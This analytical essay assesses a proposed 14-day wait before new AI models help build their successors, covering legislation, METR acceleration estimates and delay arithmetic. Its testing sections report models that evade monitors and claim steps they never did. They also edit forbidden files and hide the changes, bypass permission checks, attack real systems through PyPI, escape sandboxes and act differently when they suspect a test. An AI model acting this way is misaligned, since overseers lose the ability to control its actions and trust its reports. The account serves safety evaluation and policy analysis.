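OpenAI's plan is much closer to Amodei's fifth principle, which ties capability to safety, than to his waiting period. A safety threshold can hold back a company for years if its safeguards are poor, but a company that meets the standard can use its new model for capabilities research on the first day. Amodei wants both a threshold and a waiting period, which would delay every company for the same fixed time, however careful it is. OpenAI's plan leaves more undecided than his, since Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

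They do suggest a measure, perplexity, and the law Amodei wants would also need one. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", and Parekh says Amodei credits the company for the idea. But it would be a seriously flawed trigger for a waiting period because it mainly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text, so a law that relied on perplexity alone could miss the upgrades that help most with building a successor.

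In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's goals, along with finding ways for people to stay involved in self-improvement. The law Amodei wants would prevent OpenAI from using a significantly better version of such a researcher on the next frontier model for two or three months.

In September, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models without waiting for others, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such costs. OpenAI uses its experience to argue for shared rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Its pause also shows that a leading company can bear a delay alone,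 at least for a while and after a serious incident.

The day before Amodei's essay, Constantin reports, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. DeepMind was not responding to the waiting period. But if AI-assisted development is producing gains like that, a company that delays it for 60 days while its rivals continue gives up more than it would have a year earlier.

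### Prospects for a law

Amodei's proposals have so far made little progress in Washington. Parekh says the government "called it a hoax" when Amodei published the first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes "a chilly reception" for his ideas outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled because Republicans have followed President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

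The Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. But Trump could veto it, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His administration has been more receptive to outside scrutiny. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. A waiting period is more demanding for companies because it restricts the research itself.

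In his post on X, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five of his principles, including the waiting period, in both state and federal legislation. He expects intense lawmaking over the next few months and plans to be closely involved, but he did not name a bill that contains a waiting period.

Anthropic's draft legislation predates the proposal. In mid-2026 the company published a policy framework for advanced AI, the AAIF, which went beyond transparency rules and called for testing and audits that could block a model's release. Some congressional offices then asked for a version in legal language. Amodei says the text that leaked in the autumn was an attempt to provide one and was never meant as a complete bill. Anthropic's policy staff were working separately on the ideas in his first pacing essay. That work took longer because slowing down in this way was new even inside AI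 companies. So if the leaked text has no waiting period, that would not show whether Anthropic wants one in law.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic should not have made the leaked text look like a finished bill, and that its clause overriding state laws was too broad. He says he had not read the text because the company was not yet seriously trying to pass a law.

Amodei's account of earlier bills suggests what a waiting period would need to become law. In 2024 he spent weeks on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, drafting alternatives and trying to reduce industry opposition. He had concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and Anthropic did not yet count as large. The other companies still found the amended version too strict, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, had to be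 weaker than Anthropic wanted before a second large company would stop opposing it. By this standard, Amodei needs at least one big rival to tolerate a 60-day wait, but OpenAI supports a different kind of limit.

Amodei blames some AI safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill in 2024, which he thinks helped create the coalition against regulation that dominated the next two years. That view might lead him to prefer a modest first period that an agency can extend. Congress could pass the law with a 60-day wait, and the agency could lengthen it as evidence accumulated. The risk is that an agency under a hostile president would never extend it.

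A state could act before Congress does. Amodei says SB 53 made it possible to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he describes the law in Illinois as the strongest in the country. A waiting period would matter most in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters. But Congress could cancel a state's waiting period by passing a weaker federal law that overrides state rules. Amodei thinks federal law should instead set a minimum, which would let states keep stricter rules.

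Amodei is unsure whether Anthropic will draft legal text again. The company may instead publish a less formal framework for legislators to use in their own bills, and revise it as AI advances and as the company learns from its voluntary measures. Anthropic's experience with its own 14-day wait could therefore affect how long a wait it asks legislators to require and how it words the requirement.

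## What can be learned about a new model in two weeks

Amodei thinks a waiting period keeps people in the loop while each model helps to build the next, and leaves time for fuller safety testing and better security. The 14-day rule doesn't require any particular testing or security work, so how much gets done depends on the staff. Anthropic tried a much shorter review in February 2026 and later described what it had missed, which gives some evidence of how much they could do.

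### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to give staff a new model as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. Early results for Claude Mythos Preview suggested a large jump in capability, so Anthropic held back the first usable version for 24 hours. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), the Anthropic report on the model, this was meant to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its own systems. During that time, only a small group of testers had access, and nobody could run the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code, where it would carry out long tasks on real computers. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, called this 24-hour review an important detail that others had overlooked.

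Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents to see how the new model handled them. They checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation, and staff got the model on 24 February.

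The review found that Mythos Preview refused to steal anything, but was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew to be wrong. The team saw no evidence that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with Anthropic's, and recommended going ahead.

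The most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using the model. By 7 April, six weeks later, Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page. In one case the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the files' history. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

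The company has explained why the review missed all this. Its automated testing program cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, and the worst behaviour is rare, so testers need a large number of sessions to see it. Only a few people had access to the model, which limited the variety of tasks they gave it. With only 24 hours, testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

Fourteen days would ease the time pressure, and the exemption for safety and security work would let more people use the model on more varied tasks. But the incidents arose in ordinary technical work, such as managing evaluations and editing code. If Anthropic reads its rule broadly, the new model can't be used for much of that work until day 15, and some faults will appear only after the wait has ended.

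### The work that could fill 14 days

Automated tests of dangerous abilities are fairly quick. Testers give the model suitable tools, often use a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and score its performance. Anthropic runs these tests on several checkpoints during training. Trials with human experts are slower, so for Mythos Preview the company ran them on an earlier checkpoint and relied on the automated scores to argue that the final model had similar abilities. A 14-day wait would give Anthropic time to run at least some of these trials on the finished model.

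*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such trial from November, in which experts had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

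A trial like this fits easily into two weeks if the participants and graders are ready, but interpreting the result is harder. Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, and he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Extra days do not make the result easier to interpret unless the company decides beforehand what result would worry it.

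Tests of research ability have a different weakness, because models now do too well on them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests in this area no longer separated one model from the next, so the company's February judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By August its best task-based tests could no longer separate models either, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). A survey is awkward during the wait, because staff would have to judge how well the model does research that the rule forbids them to give it. They could try it on practice problems, but those are the kind of test that is no longer informative.

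To test for deception and cheating, one model plays the user in an invented situation, the new model responds, and a grader scores its behaviour. The tests produce transcripts and rates, such as how often the model misleads people. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and specialists read hundreds or thousands of them. The whole alignment assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time, spread over the later stages of training. Ten specialists working 40-hour weeks could supply 800 hours in two weeks, if the tests already worked. After the February review, Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier checkpoint.

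Researchers inspect a model's internal workings by recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They have linked some patterns in these numbers to concepts such as concealment and rule-breaking. When early versions of Mythos Preview hid evidence of what they had done, such patterns were active even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Researchers can also suppress a pattern and see whether the model then behaves differently. The February team did a simple version of this within its 24 hours, so much more can be done in two weeks.

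Reviewing early use requires logs of what the model does for staff and a monitoring system that flags suspicious sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that in rare cases the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

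A review of this kind can find problems only in the sessions it covers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case from the August report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. Useful work can also serve as testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that, before its release, the model helped engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations.

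Protecting a model's weights has no obvious end point. Security staff limit who and what can access the weights, attack their own defences, and fix the holes they find. Two weeks is a short time for this work. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining to improve security and alignment. That delay is at least three times as long as the 14-day wait.

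Good protection also has to be in place from the first day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, apparently through the credentials of someone at a contractor. They used the model for two weeks before the press reported their access, though there is no sign that they obtained its weights.

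### Rare faults and long sessions

Some of the faults Anthropic most wants to find are extremely rare. In early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. If a fault occurs independently in one session in *n* on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* sessions is about 1 − e^(−*N*/*n*). For a one-in-a-million fault, testers have roughly a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 sessions, and they need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance.

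The number of sessions therefore matters more than the number of days, and testers can run many sessions at once. They can also design situations in which the model is more likely to misbehave, if they know what those situations are.

That last condition mattered in 2026. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had given each model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

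Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the longest would not have fitted into the February review. A 14-day wait has 336 hours, enough for many such runs. But Anthropic had found no evidence of misalignment this severe in its testing before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world, though it has now added one. A longer wait would have exposed the problem earlier only if someone had thought of that test.

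### Models that recognise a test

Testing is less informative if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability methods on transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, and in about 29% of them it found signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was in a test. The model can do this while mentioning little of it in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough that, with its other evidence, it still understood the model reasonably well.

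A model may behave better when it thinks somebody is checking. Mythos 5 gave some evidence of this when researchers questioned it about the PyPI attack. It was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Mythos 5's behaviour during the attack points to the opposite problem, in which a model behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore does not fully explain the attack, and Anthropic now describes its reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

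Newer models are better in this respect, though it is hard to know by how much. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on a real network.

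Such reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the written reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Two weeks gives researchers time to try several versions of a test and compare them with real use, but they do not yet have a reliable way to make a test look real.

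### Faults that take months to find

One of the four attacks, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took place in January. Anthropic discovered it in August, though the record had existed all along. The company's first search missed a set of transcripts that it later found while gathering material for METR, and it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic would have caught this attack during a two-week wait in January only if somebody had read the right transcript.

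Anthropic's first attempt to explain the attacks shows what a company can do in less than 14 days. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic went through 141,006 runs and found three incidents. Anthropic published its findings nine days after the announcement, on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found three of the four cases and concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of a simulation. After a longer study, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. METR's independent investigation of the same incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

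The cause of a fault can take even longer to establish. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more pleasant to use, and Anthropic chose it. The company concluded that removing the exercises had been a mistake only after the attacks and further experiments. The lower score had been a sign of the problem, but nobody could tell that when the company chose between the versions.

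Some problems are found late for reasons that have little to do with how long anyone studies a new model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The fault was in where Anthropic had switched the filters on, so a pause in research use would not have revealed it.

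On this evidence, 14 days is enough to repeat the February review with longer sessions and more users. It is too short to find rare faults reliably or to explain a serious one. Fixing a fault would take even longer, since that usually requires further training and then more tests.

### When the test is the danger

Testers push a model towards its most dangerous behaviour, often with some of its safeguards switched off. In July 2026, during such a test at OpenAI, agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face.

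In Anthropic's four cases, the test gave the Claude models both the opportunity and the reason to attack real systems. The models did so while trying to solve the exercises testers had given them, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond those exercises.

Other tests have had similar problems on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

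Gangwar mentions the Hugging Face break-in and the PyPI upload as background to Anthropic's new measures, but both happened during testing, which the 14-day wait allows. The wait could even make such accidents more likely if a company rushed its riskiest tests into those two weeks, when it knew least about the model. Better containment deals with the problem more directly. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test or training run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual protections against hacking.

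### No published test plan

Anthropic has not published a list of tests for the 14 days or named a result that would extend the wait. It has given a condition for extending a different measure, the delay to pretraining. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could prolong that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

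The February review lasted only a day, but it was stricter than the fixed 14-day wait because staff could not use Mythos Preview in their agentic tools until research leaders had seen the findings and lifted the block. Anthropic said in April that it would repeat the review for future models. If it still does, a bad result could keep a new model out of those tools altogether, and so out of most capabilities research, for longer than two weeks. The company has not explained how the review relates to the wait.

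## How much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research

When Anthropic keeps its newest model out of capabilities research, an older model does the work instead, so Anthropic loses only the newest model's advantage over the older one. Nobody has published a company-wide measurement of that advantage. METR has made a broader estimate of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models than it used to, and how much of the change is due to AI.

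### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The estimate appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

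METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed with the conclusion. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

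The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

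If each model helps to build the next, the whole trend line should get steeper, whereas a single jump could come from one unusually large model or one good idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph on LessWrong and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well, which would still mean that Anthropic's progress has sped up.

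Readers cannot check the rest of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

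### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on how much AI contributes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

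Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives another possible cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That would be an advance in method, regardless of whether people or AI wrote the code. It is a weaker explanation for METR's result, because Anthropic was already selling reasoning models for much of METR's baseline period.

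Staff report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February staff survey, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Engineers also produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

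A large gain in researchers' productivity may only double overall progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Models improve because developers find better methods and train with more compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the methods speed up, the methods must advance three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same compute requires researchers to work nine times as fast.

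Cotra's own range at this step is about 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to roughly 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea takes more work. The result is close to what staff reported in the polls, but every step depends on uncertain assumptions, including that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before.

### From 2 to 1.7

The useful number for a waiting period is the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster progress goes with AI's help than without it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1.7, using METR's figures.

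If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a multiplicative scale, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Other causes contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. Adding the contributions instead of multiplying them gives nearly the same answer, since 80% of the extra 1 is 0.8, for a speed-up of 1.8. AI's factor is uncertain because the overall pace is uncertain. It is about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times the old rate, and about 2.4 if progress is 3 times the old rate.

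Even the central figure surprised professional AI forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026 at less than 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### Tadepalli's objection

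METR ruled out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic also uses compute to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute accounts for much of what METR credits to AI. He borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Software" means the methods and code used to build models, and "labour" includes work by people and by AI. Labour and research compute are each worth more when there is more of the other. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas, the chips used to test them become more valuable, so the company has a reason to buy more chips or move some from other work. Under the formula, with a fixed human staff and a constant price for compute, it is worth doubling research compute whenever AI doubles labour.

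Suppose AI doubles Anthropic's research labour and Anthropic also doubles its compute. Doubling labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Together they double progress, and on the multiplicative scale AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result of applying this split to METR's 80%. AI's share of the acceleration falls to 44%, which still makes it the largest single cause. Research compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% is unexplained. The table converts these shares into factors in the same way as before.

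| Cause | METR's guess | Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 80%, a factor of 1.74 | 44%, a factor of 1.36 |
| Research compute | Not separated | 36%, a factor of 1.28 |
| Everything else | 20%, a factor of 1.15 | 20%, a factor of 1.15 |

His account also makes the doubling easier to explain. Under the formula, researchers must be about seven times as productive to triple the pace of software progress if research compute is fixed, but only three times as productive if compute grows in step with labour.

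The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each one may cost more than the last. Tadepalli concedes this, but calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He also does not believe that Anthropic was simply slow to move its chips, because that would bring AI's share to 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

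Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said staff were now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. METR saw no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can keep adding more. He also suggests that the two sides could both be right, since METR may have credited the extra compute to AI because it became worth having only once AI could supply enough ideas to test.

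Figures on how much compute Anthropic devotes to research would help settle the matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. But during METR's investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

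### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

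Anthropic approached the threshold over several months. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that its private estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

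Anthropic then told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second filing. In it, the company bases the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed progress.

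Tadepalli's objection concerns the condition about causes. The acceleration from added research compute should not count if Anthropic would have added that compute anyway. But if Anthropic added it because AI had made compute more useful, counting the acceleration is reasonable, and the word "plausibly" allows the company to do so.

METR calls this an early-warning threshold. Crossing it is not what triggers the 14-day wait, which Amodei announced twenty days later.

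### What a rule about models can slow

If Anthropic lost all help from AI but kept its chips, its progress would fall from twice the old rate to about 1.15 times that rate on METR's guess. On Tadepalli's split, it would fall only to about 1.5 times, because Anthropic would keep the extra research compute. A waiting period takes away far less AI help, since the older models remain in use. But the comparison shows why Tadepalli's argument favours limits on research compute over limits on models.

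A company could also offset part of the effect of a long wait by using more research compute. Suppose a new model would make researchers 20% more productive than the old one does. The formula implies that, with the same compute, using the new model would make software progress about 10% faster. A company without the new model could get the same speedup with about 25% more research compute. That would hardly be worthwhile for a two-week wait, but it might be for a 90-day wait if every later model had a similar one.

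The gap between one model and the next therefore matters most, and there is one small experiment on it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on the day of Amodei's second essay, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

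If that held for all of Anthropic's research, going back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 would cut the pace of software progress by a little over a quarter, according to the formula. This estimate probably overstates how much a waiting period would slow progress. Models help most with well-specified engineering, such as making a script run faster. Anthropic also produced Mythos Preview between these two models, so they are further apart than a new model and the one it replaces.

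The wait's effect on research could grow quickly, however. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". If a new model can do that work alone and the previous one cannot, the two-week wait will slow research much more than it does today.

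## How far a wait of 14, 60 or 90 days slows progress

Gould and Bostock quote Amodei calling the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". He thinks even a 14-day wait slows the loop somewhat, because a new model can no longer start work on its successor the day its training ends.

He is right about the extreme case. Suppose every generation takes the same amount of research, and each model makes that research go twice as fast as the model before it did. If the first successor takes 45 days, the next takes 22.5 and the one after that 11.25, and the total never exceeds 90 days, however many generations follow. No company could really do this, because training takes time on physical chips, but it is the sort of runaway that Amodei wants to prevent. A wait of any length rules it out. If a company keeps to a 14-day wait, no model it trains during a two-week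 stretch can speed up its research until that stretch is over.

A 14-day wait delays the use of each new model for AI development, but it doesn't limit how often new models come into use or how much each one improves on the last. During the wait, Anthropic can still train several more models with help from older ones. It can start using each one 14 days after that model's training ends, so new models may come into use only days apart.

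For this reason, comparing the wait to a control rod overstates the wait's effect. Operators can stop a nuclear reaction by pushing the control rods all the way in, whereas a wait only postpones each step. Delayed neutrons, the small share that emerge seconds after an atom splits, are a closer comparison. They slow the reaction's growth enough for operators to control it, but it still grows.

### What the older model does in the meantime

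Research continues during the wait, so the delay depends on how good the older model is. In the calendar example, New finishes training on 1 March, and Old carries on with the research for New's successor. Suppose the successor takes *W* days of work at the pace of people without AI. Old multiplies that pace by *a*, and New multiplies it by *b*. Without a wait, the work takes *W*/*b* days. With a wait of *L* days, Old first gets through *a* × *L* days' worth of the work and New then does the rest, so the total is

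*L* + (*W* − *a* × *L*)/*b* = *W*/*b* + *L* × (1 − *a*/*b*)

The last term is the delay. The company loses half a day of progress for each day it waits if Old is half as fast as New, and almost nothing if Old is nearly as fast.

The table uses invented values: 180 days of work, with Old doubling the human pace and New quadrupling it.

| Length of wait | Work done with Old | Work left for New | Total time | Delay |
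|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 45 days | None |
| 14 days | 28 | 152 | 52 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 120 | 60 | 75 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 180 | 0 | 90 days | 45 days |

Without a wait, the successor is ready on 15 April. A 14-day wait moves that to 22 April, a 60-day wait to 15 May and a 90-day wait to 30 May. With the 90-day wait, Old finishes the successor just as New becomes available, so New contributes nothing to it. A longer wait would not delay this successor further, because Old would still finish it on 30 May, and would only hold back the use of New on later generations.

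As long as Old does not finish first, the delay depends only on the length of the wait and on how much better New is than Old, not on *W*. Forecasters who disagree about how long the next generation will take can therefore still agree about how much a wait would add. The delay cannot exceed the wait, and it equals the wait only if the company does nothing useful in the meantime.

Today's figures suggest a small delay. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's total use of AI speeds up its research by a factor of about 1.7. If the company used no AI for 14 days, it would lose 14 × (1 − 1/1.7), or about 6 days of progress. Under its rule, however, it gives up only the newest model. METR's small trial of Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 implied that going back to the older model would slow software progress by a little over a quarter. At that rate, a 14-day wait would set progress back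 by about 4 days, a 60-day wait by about 17 and a 90-day wait by about 25. These figures are probably too high, since the trial probably overstates the gap between successive models.

### Häggström's 84 days

Häggström calculated that the 14-day waits would add a total of 84 days before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. He supposed that this point comes six generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, with one wait per generation. He also assumed that no progress happens during the waits and that they create no overhang, meaning a store of unused progress that makes the next step larger.

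His assumption sets *a* to zero in the formula, as if all research stopped for two weeks after each training run. If people kept working without any AI, and each new model would have made them four times as fast, each wait would add 10.5 days and six would add 63. If they used an older model and worked half as fast as they would with the new one, six waits would add 42 days. If each new model made research only 20% faster, six waits would add 14 days.

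So six 14-day waits could add at most 84 days, and the likely delay is much shorter. Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic and adds in a footnote that six generations "may well be a gross overestimate". Correcting his sum downward strengthens his complaint that Anthropic is offering very little.

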